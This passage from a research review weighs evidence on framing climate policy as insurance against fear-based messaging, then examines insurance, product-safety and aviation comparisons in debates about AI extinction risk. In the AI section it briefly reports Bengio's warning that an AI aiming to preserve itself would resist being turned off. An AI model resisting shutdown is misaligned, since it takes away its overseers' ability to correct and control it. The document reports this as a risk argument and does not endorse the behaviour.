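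Raimi and colleagues thought a single sentence might be too short for readers to work out what the familiar case implies, so they used longer passages. The house passage still changed very little. Neither study tested a short insurance comparison like the one Shultz and Baker used, so the results don't show how people would respond to it.

### Have later studies tested insurance wording?

No published experiment since then appears to have tested an explicit comparison between climate policy and insurance. In the recent *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, Goldwert and Vlasceanu tested 17 ways of encouraging Americans to take action on climate change, with about 1,740 people starting each one. Their descriptions of these interventions include appeals to patriotism, purity, anger and guilt, but no comparison of climate policy to insurance or to protecting a house.

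The intervention closest to an insurance comparison was a quiz about what climate change costs households, for example through energy prices and lost income. It promoted personal lifestyle changes more than any other intervention (d = 0.22 in an analysis that adjusted for time spent on each intervention). Its effect on political advocacy was only 0.09, and an effect that small could easily arise by chance among 17 attempts. The quiz told people about the loss but didn't present any policy as an insurance premium. The control group watched a video about tying knots, so some of the quiz's effect may have come just from thinking about climate change.

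About 1,000 to 1,300 people in each group completed the study, enough to reliably detect effects of roughly 0.12. Testing an insurance framing requires a sample this large because even successful climate messages tend to have small effects. In a study by Jan Voelkel and colleagues, described by the Stanford Woods Institute, the most effective message for increasing belief in rising temperatures raised it by only a few percentage points.

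Pollsters have asked about insurance as a household bill that climate change raises, rather than as a comparison. In a March 2025 poll reported by Climate Power (2025), an advocacy group, 78% of 1,520 registered voters found a message about the cost of climate disasters persuasive. The message mentioned rising home insurance rates along with disrupted food supplies and disaster recovery spending, so we can't tell from this figure how much the insurance part contributed. People may also call a message persuasive without being persuaded by it, as the helpfulness ratings for the disease passage suggest.

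Insurance costs did less well as a reason for climate action when Third Way's *Have Rising Insurance Rates Made Americans More Supportive of Climate Action?* asked about them separately. Respondents preferred "preventing natural disasters" to "lowering insurance costs" by 12 points. Among those with homeowners' insurance, 37% called it a big expense, rising to 51% in the Southeast. Comparing climate action to insurance relies on people seeing a premium as a modest cost, which it no longer is for many of these homeowners.

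## Do risk and preparedness messages win over climate sceptics?

Advocates recommend the insurance comparison mostly for conservatives, the hardest audience to persuade on climate policy in the United States. Apart from the house comparison, researchers have tested almost nothing close to it on conservatives. They have, however, tested disaster warnings, appeals to national security and calls to prepare for bad weather on Republicans. Most of these messages changed little, and some may have hardened opposition.

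### Zhou's disaster message

The most discouraging results come from *Full of Hot Air* (Zhou, 2016), a doctoral dissertation at Duke University. In March 2014 Jack Zhou divided 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents (476 by the dissertation's count) into nine groups. The control group read only that climate change had become one of the most discussed issues in American politics. The other eight groups each read a paragraph in which a fictional former congressman, Jay Goreham, called on the government to act. Goreham was a Republican in half of the paragraphs and a Democrat in the rest, and he gave one of four reasons: the free market, national security, the global poor or natural disasters.

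In a commentary for the website RealClimate, Zhou describes the last of these themes as natural disaster preparation, but the paragraph doesn't mention preparation. It warns that storms like Hurricane Sandy will get stronger and more frequent, that they endanger New York and New Orleans, and that the devastation should make all elected leaders act immediately. An insurance framing would have said that the worst might never happen and that protection is cheap. Zhou's text is closer to the alarming messages that insurance language is supposed to replace, and he had classed it in advance as a Democratic theme.

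Afterwards, participants answered three questions about regulation, taxes and the role of government. Zhou combined their answers into a score from 0 (highly opposed to government action on climate change) to 18 (highly supportive). The control group averaged 8.6. The table shows the difference between each other group's average and the control group's, with an asterisk marking statistically significant differences.

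| Theme | Republican speaker | Democratic speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Free market | −1.79 | −0.79 |
| National security | −2.46* | −2.33* |
| Global poor | −0.22 | −2.38* |
| Natural disasters | −0.49 | −0.50 |

The disaster message lowered support by about half a point whichever party Goreham belonged to. This effect (size roughly 0.1) could easily be due to chance. With only about 53 people in each group, the true effect of the Republican version could be anything from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 1.5. So in the sample as a whole, there's no good evidence that the disaster theme either persuaded people or backfired.

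The national security message did worst, although Zhou had expected it to suit Republicans. This result is discouraging for advocates who hope that conservatives will listen to talk of military planning. However, Zhou's text warned of hostile regimes and the spread of dangerous weapons, which is unlikely to have reassured readers.

The backlash came almost entirely from the 37% of participants who said they were very or extremely interested in politics. Among them, reading any of the eight messages lowered support by 3.2 points on average, compared with 0.2 points among everyone else. The disaster message lowered it by 2.3 points with a Republican speaker and 2.9 with a Democratic one. Neither fall was statistically significant, but these groups had only about 19 people each. Politically interested readers of the disaster message also said they were less likely to act on climate change themselves,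 such as by joining an environmental organisation or changing what they buy. Their answers fell by 0.97 and 0.65 on a five-point scale, and both differences were significant.

Zhou attributes the backlash to motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge information by whether it supports what one wants to believe. For a committed Republican, doubt about climate policy may be part of belonging to the party. When a message threatens that identity, the reader thinks of objections and can come away more certain than before. People who follow politics closely notice the threat sooner and have more objections ready. If this explanation is right, readers should also feel less torn, and those who had read a message did report less mixed feelings than the control group.

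This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because Zhou didn't record anyone's objections. He also found it telling that all eight messages lowered support, but he compared them all with the same 53 or so people. If those people were unusually favourable to climate policy, that alone could make every message appear to lower support. For the whole sample, the eight messages lowered support by an average of 1.3 points, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.073).

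Jerry Taylor changed his mind over several years, with help from a risk manager, even though he argued about climate policy for a living, which should have made him among the hardest people to persuade if Zhou is right. Zhou's participants read only one paragraph, by a politician they had never heard of, whose surname may have reminded some of them of Al Gore. Zhou thinks advocates could use their effort better on Democrats and independents, many of whom agree with them but don't treat climate change as a priority. He still thinks some Republicans can be persuaded.

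### Other reasons for the same policies

Bernauer and McGrath, in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, found that justifying climate policy on other grounds worked no better than saying it would reduce climate risk. In two experiments with 1,664 Americans, participants read that climate policy would reduce the risks of climate change, or that it would help the economy, build stronger communities or improve public health. Bernauer and McGrath then measured support for climate policies and willingness to act personally. Among people who doubted that climate change was serious, some of the estimated effects of the other justifications on policy support were negative and fairly large, though they could have been due to chance.

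Bernauer and McGrath advise policymakers to keep climate risk reduction as their main argument, since changing it would take time and political capital for no clear gain. This advice only weakly supports risk language, because the experiments used the climate risk text as their baseline and so can't show whether it persuaded anyone.

In the same experiments, a considerable share of the participants who didn't think climate change was a serious problem still supported government action on it. This finding is more useful to people who favour the insurance argument, which Shultz aimed at those who doubt the danger but might pay something to be safe. The experiments don't show why these participants supported action, and some may have just wanted cleaner air.

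Bernauer and McGrath suspect that reading one more text makes little difference because Americans have already heard so many claims and counterclaims about climate change. If they are right, insurance language might have a small advantage, because newspapers have seldom used it and fewer readers will have made up their minds about it.

Outside experiments, people who hear arguments for climate action also hear arguments against it. *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) accounted for this in an experiment that began on the same day as Zhou's. In it, 1,591 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk each read one of ten invented news articles. Some articles presented climate action as an economic opportunity, a matter of national security, a Christian duty to care for creation, or a benefit to public health, and others used none of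 these themes. Half of the articles also contained a message denying that people are changing the climate.

The four positive themes had little or no effect on what people believed about climate change. The denial message lowered belief in human-caused climate change, trust in climate science, awareness of the consequences and support for cutting emissions aggressively. It had a bigger effect on conservatives than on moderates and liberals. The sample was more liberal and better educated than the general public, so its average effect on the public could be larger.

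In principle, an insurance framing should withstand denial better than any of these four themes, because people can accept it while thinking the sceptics could be right. People buy fire insurance knowing that their house will probably never burn. If readers had thought about emission cuts in the same way, they might still have supported paying a modest price after a denial message left them with some doubt. Their support fell, which suggests that few of them thought this way. But nobody had asked them to, and the denial message also made the consequences seem less serious, which would put off insurance buyers too. A fair test would pair an insurance message with a denial message, and McCright and colleagues' design would suit it well.

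### When the odds make no difference

People buying insurance are supposed to consider both how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Wang, Tan and Tsai (2025), in *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences*, tested whether Republicans do this when they think about floods. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a scenario to estimate the separate effect of each.

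In February and March 2025, 700 Republicans read a statement, attributed to the US Geological Survey, that greenhouse gas emissions change the climate and so increase the risk of floods. They then read about five imaginary floods. After each, they said how strongly they supported government spending to cut emissions and to build flood defences, how important climate change was compared with other issues, and whether they would share their opinions with other Republicans.

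| Feature of the flood | The two versions | Effect on climate attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "Extremely likely" or "slightly likely" | Largely none |
| Severity | About 100 dead and 100 injured, or a handful injured | 3 to 10 percentage points |
| Area affected | Home to many Republican voters or many Democratic voters | 2 to 5 percentage points |
| Place | The reader's own county or a far-away state | Largely none |
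| Timing | In one year or in ten | Largely none |

If participants took "extremely likely" to mean a 90% chance and "slightly likely" to mean 20%, the severe flood would kill 90 people on average in the first case and 20 in the second. Someone who cared about expected losses would think the first flood much more worth preventing, and a risk-averse person would still see a large difference. But participants' support for cutting emissions was about the same in both cases.

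This is partly good news for advocates who use an insurance framing. They have to admit that the disaster probably won't happen, but the admission may lose them little support. But people who ignore the odds aren't reasoning in the way the comparison requires. If they respond mainly to the number of dead, advocates will gain more by describing a worse disaster than by explaining that a modest premium is sensible when the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. That would push advocates back towards the frightening messages they hoped to avoid.

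These results don't show that probability never matters. Wang and colleagues described the likelihood of floods in words instead of numbers, and even a "slightly likely" flood is far more likely than the catastrophes in most insurance arguments. In Slovic and colleagues' farming game, far fewer players insured against the rarest loss than against the most likely one. People may treat "slightly" and "extremely" likely floods much the same and still dismiss a danger of 1 in 500. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, because none of their floods was that unlikely.

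There is also some evidence that doubt about the outcome weakens a warning. McCright and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Morton and colleagues, who varied how uncertain the effects of climate change appeared to be. High uncertainty made people less willing to act when the message was about possible losses, but made no difference when it was about the possibility of avoiding them. An insurance framing includes both a loss and protection from it, so which one an advocate emphasises may matter.

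The effect of who lives in the flooded area also fits earlier work. In an experiment by Hart and Nisbet that McCright and colleagues also describe, Republicans became less supportive of climate policy after reading about victims who lived far away and were unlike them. Reading about local victims like themselves made no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest telling Republicans about the danger to other Republicans, which might do more than stressing the risk to everybody. Fire insurance has this advantage because it protects the buyer's own family. A national carbon tax would protect people all over the world, and comparing it to home insurance doesn't change that.

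### Preparing for bad weather

Republicans are more receptive to protection from the weather. *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025), a draft from Northwestern University, reports a December 2024 survey of 1,516 Republicans. The researchers expected adaptation to appeal to conservatives because it fits with self-reliance and the culture of "prepping", or getting ready for emergencies. They also cite a study in which Republicans reported doing more than Democrats to prepare for severe weather, as long as the questions didn't mention climate change.

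Half of the participants answered questions about adapting to "extreme weather", and the other half answered the same questions about extreme weather "brought on by human-induced climate change". Both groups then answered mitigation questions that all mentioned climate change. The table gives average support for government policies on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Policies | Questions about extreme weather only | Questions that blamed climate change |
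|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 4.59 | 4.23 |
| Mitigation | 4.18 | 4.17 |

Participants clearly preferred adaptation to mitigation, by 0.41 points, when the questions left out climate change. When human-induced climate change was given as the cause, the gap was only 0.06 points, small enough to be chance. The wording had an effect size of 0.22 on support for adaptation, which is small but larger than most effects in this field. The effect was 0.30 among strong Republicans, who made up about two thirds of the sample. The wording made no clear difference among weaker Republicans, but the difference between the two groups could also be chance. Bayes and colleagues also cite a study by Carman and colleagues in which Republicans supported adaptation more when researchers replaced "climate change" with "extreme weather".

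The comparison between adaptation and mitigation is less reliable than the comparison between wordings. The adaptation policies included stricter building codes and tax credits for people who buy pumps or sandbags, while the mitigation policies included a tax on businesses that emit a lot of greenhouse gas. Some Republicans may have objected to the tax more than to its purpose.

One of the adaptation policies would require businesses in risky areas to buy weather-related insurance, but Bayes and colleagues averaged the answers on all four policies, so there is no separate figure for it. They also asked participants what they would do themselves, and Republicans were less willing to adapt than to cut emissions. The adaptation measures included buying sandbags and improving their home insurance, while the measures for cutting emissions included efficient light bulbs and green electricity. Bayes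 and colleagues suggest that people saw light bulbs as a way to save money and sandbags as an extra expense. People who approve of being prepared don't always want to pay for it, which is also true of flood insurance.

Advocates of emission cuts can't easily use this advantage. A governor can build a sea wall without saying why the sea is rising, but a speaker who describes a carbon tax as insurance has to say what it insures against. Bayes and colleagues also worry that winning support for flood defences without mentioning climate change might do nothing for mitigation, or even undermine it. In their experiment, leaving out climate change neither helped nor harmed support for mitigation, which was almost the same whichever questions people had answered first.

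Still, their wording mentioned climate change and also attributed it to people, which many Republicans dispute. Shultz and Baker avoided this by conceding that the human role was open to question. Saying "if the scientists turn out to be right" might lose fewer Republicans than saying they are right. None of these experiments tested that difference, even though it is the main reason for using an insurance argument with sceptics.

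Experience of a disaster may also soften opposition. *Baptism by wildfire*, a study based on a 2019 survey in California, found that Republicans were generally more opposed than Democrats to spending public money on protection from wildfires. Republicans who lived near past fires were less opposed to helping homeowners upgrade their properties or move somewhere safer. They may differ from other Republicans in ways the survey didn't capture, so the fires may not fully explain the result. Even if they do, insurance arguments are meant to persuade people who haven't yet experienced a disaster.

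### Lower insurance bills as a reason to act

Advocates have also tried appealing to people's actual insurance bills. In July and August 2025, Third Way, a centre-left think tank, and the polling firm Impact Research surveyed 1,000 likely voters nationwide and 600 more in five southern states. Voters preferred preventing disasters to lowering insurance costs as a reason to act, by 12 points. Only 10% chose the message about insurance costs as the most effective. Even in the southern states, where premiums are higher and rising fast, only 14% did.

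Most of these voters understood that climate change makes disasters more frequent and that disasters raise the cost of insurance. But they worried more about the price of groceries, and they wanted relief from high bills sooner than climate policy could provide it.

The poll tested a promise that climate action would make household insurance cheaper, not the claim that climate policy is like insurance. The two arguments could appeal to different voters. A voter who resents a home insurance bill might like the promise of a lower one but dislike hearing that a carbon tax is another premium. Another voter might think insurance is worth the money and accept the comparison, but doubt that emission cuts would ever lower the bill. Preventing disasters, the reason voters preferred, is arguably closer to what people mean when they call climate policy insurance, since emission cuts are supposed to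 make the loss less likely or less severe.

The poll covered voters in general, so it provides little evidence about sceptics. Its most successful messages were about future generations and keeping threatened regions liveable. According to one of them, many Americans could have to abandon their towns or could die by 2050.

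## Do calmer messages avoid the charge of alarmism?

Advocates who prefer insurance language to warnings of doom often assume that people reject frightening messages. The best-known evidence for this is a pair of small experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011. They focused on people who believe that the world is just and that people generally get what they deserve. Someone with this belief may find it hard to accept that children will suffer for emissions they had no part in, and may resolve the conflict by doubting that the planet is warming.

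According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, 97 Berkeley students in the first experiment read a news article that began with facts from the United Nations climate panel. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce emissions. Students who read the apocalyptic version became more sceptical about global warming, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Strong believers in a just world who read about solutions became less sceptical.

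In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences designed to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* gives "Somehow justice will always prevail" as an example of the first kind. The volunteers then watched a video of innocent children in danger. Those who had unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing were more sceptical and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. The experiment had no calmer video for comparison, so it can't show that a calmer one would have done better.

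Both articles in the first experiment described a serious problem, but only one offered solutions, so even that experiment didn't quite compare alarm with calm. Like the more successful article, an insurance framing presents both a danger and protection from it. However, the students who read about solutions could hope that technology would deal with the problem, whereas people have to pay for insurance.

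With about 48 students reading each article, the first experiment could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.57 or more, far larger than most climate messages produce. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered and, together with Feinberg, proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people, almost 50 times as many. The original results are weak evidence that dire messages backfire, even though people often cite them.

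### Mixed results on fear

Frightening messages persuade people on many subjects. In *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, Rode and Ditto cite an analysis of many studies in which fear reliably changed attitudes, especially when the message also told people what they could do. The findings on climate change conflict. In some experiments, frightening messages made people more concerned or more willing to cut emissions. One study linked fear to support for climate policy among conservatives but not among liberals, the opposite of what advocates of calmer messages would expect. In another, a frightening message did little to persuade sceptics. Rode and Ditto conclude that no emotional approach clearly works for sceptics or for people in general.

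One of the studies they cite in favour of fear found that a threatening message about climate change made people see more risk and feel readier to campaign. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues later repeated the study with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*. They could not reproduce these effects, according to FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies. This weakens the case for frightening people, but it doesn't show that fear puts them off.

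People may also expect more backlash than there is. In a series of US surveys, climate advocates predicted that real news articles about climate change would leave sceptics unmoved, and sceptics predicted that the articles would harden their views. Sceptics who read the articles became more concerned, although the effects on their behaviour and policy support varied. The politically interested Republicans in Zhou's study reacted much worse, but they had read a politician's appeal rather than a news report.

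Alarm may be better at getting attention than at getting people to act. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes an experiment comparing climate messages among more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. In an essay for Resilience, researchers from the project joked that someone who feels doomed might lie on the couch on election day and post catastrophic memes, and wrote that this was "pretty much what we found". The Center for Media at Risk (2026) reports that people wanted to read and share real climate stories more when the headline and opening sentence stressed either a crisis or an opportunity. Readers of the crisis versions felt worse and remembered less of what they had read.

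### War and race metaphors

A 2017 study by Stephen Flusberg, Paul Thibodeau and Teenie Matlock suggests that calmer messages are not always better. According to The Conversation, the researchers asked 3,000 Americans online to read a short invented article that described efforts to cut emissions as either a war or a race. People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and were more willing to change their behaviour.

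Other participants read an article with neither metaphor, and their answers tended to fall between those of the other two groups. The race metaphor may therefore have made climate change seem less serious, which would explain some of the gap between the war and race groups. Insurance language is milder still and could have the same effect, though a race doesn't suggest prudence as insurance does.

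Gaele and colleagues adapted these articles for an experiment in which 126 people answered questions about fear and support for climate action before and after reading. To make the war version frightening, they added exclamation marks and the line "We must keep the enemy away from us!" They also kept a 2025 deadline in the war version but cut it from the neutral one. Any difference between the two groups could therefore be due to the deadline or the punctuation as well as to the metaphor.

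| Article | Fear before | Fear after | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 11.70 | 13.60 | 28.86 | 29.64 |
| Neutral | 11.98 | 12.76 | 29.38 | 29.21 |

Fear scores could range from 8 to 48, so even people who had read the war article were not very frightened. Their fear rose reliably, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups afterwards (p = 0.41). The increase was statistically significant among the 32 Republicans who read the war article (p = 0.02) but not among the 31 who read the neutral one (p = 0.10). That doesn't show that the war article frightened Republicans more.

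Support for climate action rose by 0.78 points after the war article and fell by 0.17 after the neutral one. The 0.95-point gap is less than a tenth of a standard deviation and came mainly from Democrats, whose fear had not clearly risen. Republicans became more afraid but hardly changed their views. Fear therefore doesn't seem to explain the extra support. Frightening Republicans also did not appear to turn them against climate policy, although a group of 32 is too small to rule out a modest backlash.

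### Hopeless and hopeful messages

Some warnings go beyond alarm and suggest it may be too late. In an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,760 Americans, researchers measured support for the climate measures in the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that included $369 billion to fight climate change. Some participants first read that climate change "may soon outpace our ability to adapt" and that people were causing a mass extinction. Independents who read this supported the law less. Crediting the law to President Biden and the Democrats also reduced support among both Republicans and independents.

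The independents' reaction makes sense even in insurance terms. Nobody would pay to insure a house that is already burning down, and people who think climate policy has come too late have no reason to pay for it. An insurance framing should not have this problem, because it assumes that people can still avoid the loss. Neither should a frightening message that makes clear there is still time to act.

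Other researchers compared messages about the opportunities in climate action with messages about the threats of climate change. They showed 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of messages and asked which would make them more likely to support climate policy. Messages about opportunities did better in China, the UK and the US. Messages about threats did better in Germany, and there was no clear difference in India. The preference for opportunities was stronger among people who weren't concerned about climate change, mainly because of the British and American participants.

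Advocates most hope to reach those unconcerned people with an insurance framing, but it isn't clear that they would see it as a positive message. They might see Margaret Thatcher's version that way, because she promised cleaner air and lower energy costs. But a speaker who offers only protection against a disaster is still talking about a threat. Participants also had to choose one message from each pair even if they opposed every climate policy, so the experiment measured their preferences between messages, not their support.

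### Does alarming language sound exaggerated?

As far as is known, none of these experiments asked readers whether the writer was exaggerating, which is the core of the charge of alarmism. Their other measures cannot answer that question. Feinberg and Willer measured scepticism about warming and willingness to act. Flusberg and his colleagues measured beliefs, perceived risk and urgency, and willingness to change behaviour. Gaele and colleagues measured fear, anger and support for climate action. The experiments on hopeless and hopeful messages measured support for a law and preferences between messages.

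In a 2010 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans thought concerns about global warming were exaggerated, up from 31% in 1997 (Medical Xpress, 2010). Polls like these can't show whether alarming language caused the rise.

In the closest experimental test, *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) compared the terms "climate emergency", "climate crisis" and "climate change" in news posts on Twitter. The posts covered the effects of climate change, action against it, or both. The study had 2,333 participants, according to the New Statesman (2021). Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that the choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, support for policy or intended political action. But "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy.

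The stronger word therefore slightly reduced credibility and had no benefit, at least after a single reading. The subject of the posts mattered more, since news about the effects of climate change caused more fear and less hope than news about action. An advocate who replaces "emergency" with "insurance" but still describes flooded cities may not sound much calmer.

There is also some evidence that people distrust displays of emotion. In six experiments, people judged emotional posts and quotations about climate change less authentic and less appropriate than more neutral ones. This supports the even tone that usually goes with insurance language. But an advocate could use the same tone without mentioning insurance, so a fair test of the insurance comparison would need to include a calm message that doesn't mention it.

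### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A speaker who uses an insurance framing has to admit that the disaster may never happen. Speakers tend to be more persuasive when they sound confident, so this admission could make the message less persuasive. Howe, MacInnis, Krosnick and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, tested this with 1,174 American adults. Some participants read only that scientists expected the sea to rise about 4 feet over the next 100 years. Others also read that it could rise by as little as 1 foot or as much as 7.

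Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that adding the range raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. The findings held regardless of party or education. Howe's *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* reports that people who read the range also thought sea level rise was a more serious problem.

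Half of the participants then read that storm surge could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". This erased the gain and left the share with high trust 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the single estimate. The researchers concluded that people accept uncertainty within limits but lose trust when scientists say they can't quantify it. That may be right, but the sentence about storm surge also made the forecast more frightening, which could explain some of the lost trust.

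Advocates of insurance often have to admit the second kind of uncertainty. Stephen Schneider could tell audiences that the risk of a house fire was below 1%, but Weitzman called his own figures for extreme warming crude, and experts on AI disagree even more widely. Giving a range might help, but one as wide as the experts' disagreement may not reassure anyone. Howe and colleagues' participants also read that the sea would rise by at least a foot, whereas George Shultz and James Baker left the human role open to question. They conceded much more, which might affect trust differently.

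Conceding a point to the other side may have its own benefits. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* mentions a study by Hendriks, Janssen and Jucks, in which people tended to credit scientists with more expertise if the scientists presented arguments on both sides. Politicians may not get the same credit, because listeners may see the concession as a tactic.

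### Can a message be too calm?

A calm comparison might also make the threat seem minor. In 2019 the *Guardian* began using "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" instead of "climate change". Its editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, quoted in *From “Climate Change” to “Climate Crisis”?*, said that the older term sounded "rather passive and gentle" for what scientists considered a catastrophe for humanity. An insurance comparison could sound even gentler, because most people know insurance as a regular bill.

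Some evidence supports this worry. Rode and Ditto describe an experiment by Hornsey and colleagues in which an optimistic message about climate change gave people more hope but lowered their sense of the risk. The message didn't make them more motivated to reduce emissions. They also cite a study by van Zomeren and colleagues in which optimistic messages raised hope without making people more willing to act together.

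The insurance comparison could also understate the threat. Most people know that insurers charge more to cover bigger risks, so if an advocate stresses that the premium is modest, listeners could reasonably conclude that the danger is modest too.

The risk of sounding too calm is probably greatest with people who are already worried. The researchers who found that Germans responded better to threats suggested that a positive message might seem to undermine the sense of emergency, because politicians and the media there had long emphasised the danger. An insurance comparison could strike a worried audience the same way. But Raimi and colleagues' passage about protecting a house didn't seem to make readers less likely to believe that unprecedented catastrophes are possible.

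## How are insurance and seat belt comparisons used in the AI debate?

People who want stricter rules for AI most often compare it to products and industries that governments already regulate. Others ask whether anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Comparisons with fire insurance and seat belts seem rarer, although the argument behind them is common. Each comparison suggests different odds of disaster and a different kind of policy.

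| Comparison | Odds of disaster | What a sensible person does |
|---|---|---|
| Fire insurance | Well under 1% a year | Pays a modest premium and goes on living in the house |
| Seat belt | Tiny on any one trip | Buckles up and drives |
| Product testing | Unknown until someone runs the test | Keeps the product off the market until it passes |
| Boarding a plane | 10% or more | Refuses to board |

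### Washing machines, planes and fire insurance

In October 2026, Microsoft president Brad Smith told the BBC and other outlets that AI systems face fewer enforceable safety rules than milk or washing machines. He wanted companies to report incidents in which AI causes harm, and governments to lead independent evaluations before a product goes on sale (Mills, 2026, *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith*). He also wanted "emergency brakes" that can shut down rogue systems.

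The washing machine comparison sounds ordinary, as advocates would want, and works without any estimate of the odds. But engineers know how a washing machine can fail, for example by flooding a kitchen or giving someone a shock. US Rep. Liccardo argues in an opinion article from his office that AI companies can't predict or explain everything their systems will do, which limits what a test can show. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, also warns that an AI with the goal of preserving itself would resist being turned off. Bengio makes a different product comparison in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he mentions thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as a case of companies putting profit before the public.

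The AI debate often includes comparisons to aviation. Ro Khanna wanted an AI agency like the ones for planes and nuclear power. Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, proposed a version of the flight recorder, which helps investigators find out why a plane crashed. Such a recorder would be useful only if people were still alive to investigate the accident.

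A person can accept such comparisons and still dismiss the idea of an AI catastrophe. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*, thinks rogue AI isn't real because people can unplug current systems, but still wants someone to monitor them, as with "airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants". The Trichordist's *Meet the New AI Boss, Worse Than the Old Internet Boss* compares AI platforms to the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous petrol tank, but focuses on everyday harms. People who support product rules for AI may therefore not support spending money to prevent extinction.

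The plane comparison is far more alarming. In *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, the political commentator BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of causing human extinction. He argues that anyone who heard such odds from a flight attendant would get off the plane, and that nobody would drink from a bottle with a 10% chance of containing poison. In *the rhetoric of ruin* (2026), an airline's chief executive tells passengers that every plane might fall out of the sky, that nobody can estimate the odds, and that the company's profits depend on their flying. In a February 2026 Fortune headline, the AI researcher Stuart Russell warned that technology executives were playing "Russian roulette". With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of death is about 17%, within Hinton's range.

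None of these is an insurance framing. A passenger who learns that the plane has a 10% chance of crashing wants to get off, and wouldn't stay aboard because a modest precaution cut the chance to 9%. The comparison is therefore a better argument for stopping AI development than for taking modest precautions. It also leaves out that nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by refusing to use AI.

Advocates may use insurance comparisons less for AI than for climate change because prominent people give such high odds of an AI catastrophe. A speaker who believes those odds has little reason to compare the risk to an unlikely event like a house fire. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Gowers writes that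 in some circles a 30% chance within five years is not an extreme position.

The clearest use of insurance as a comparison is Charles Jones's calculation of what a 1% risk is worth. Others who mention fire insurance often propose that AI companies buy real insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, begins with the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The company encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. The three writers hope insurers can reward careful AI developers in a similar way. LawAI, a legal research institute, concedes in a blog post that insurance can also lead companies to take more risks because they know they are covered.

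Explicit seat belt comparisons are harder to find, and one of the clearest comes from two critics of AI regulation.

### Why a small chance might be enough

The argument behind these comparisons can be made without mentioning insurance or seat belts. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell gives a version he calls "ultra-minimal". He thinks people will eventually develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and that a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. He also thinks nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long. In his view, people shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction, and even a 1% chance of building such a technology within a decade counts as one. He concludes that AI calls for urgent research and precautions.

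The 1% is the chance of building superintelligence, not the chance of extinction. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks superintelligence would have a 10% chance of destroying humanity would put the extinction risk at 0.1%. At that level, the best amount to spend in Jones's central case is zero. This doesn't contradict Chappell's argument, because he leaves open what the precautions should be and is only trying to answer people who say that AI safety isn't worth discussing.

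One commenter replied that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, from From the New World, gives some support for low estimates by noting that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns. Another commenter started from a 25% chance over the next hundred years, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, and divided that by five to be cautious. The resulting 0.5% still seemed worth worrying about. The rapid progress of AI makes estimates far below 1% hard to defend. The first commenter also argued that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist yet. This is a better objection to the insurance comparison because, if it is right, paying for safety research now would buy no protection.

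Huw Price, also a philosopher, wrote *Big bang, low bar* partly to criticise a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about extinction. His principle that a bigger danger needs a lower bar also affects who bears the burden of proof. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Because wrongly ignoring an extinction risk would be so harmful, Price thinks the burden falls mainly on people who want to dismiss the worry.

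Price also suggests how low the risk from AI should be. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, although its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Because AI could kill eight billion people, Price chose a stricter standard, that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the risk that people should accept from AI.

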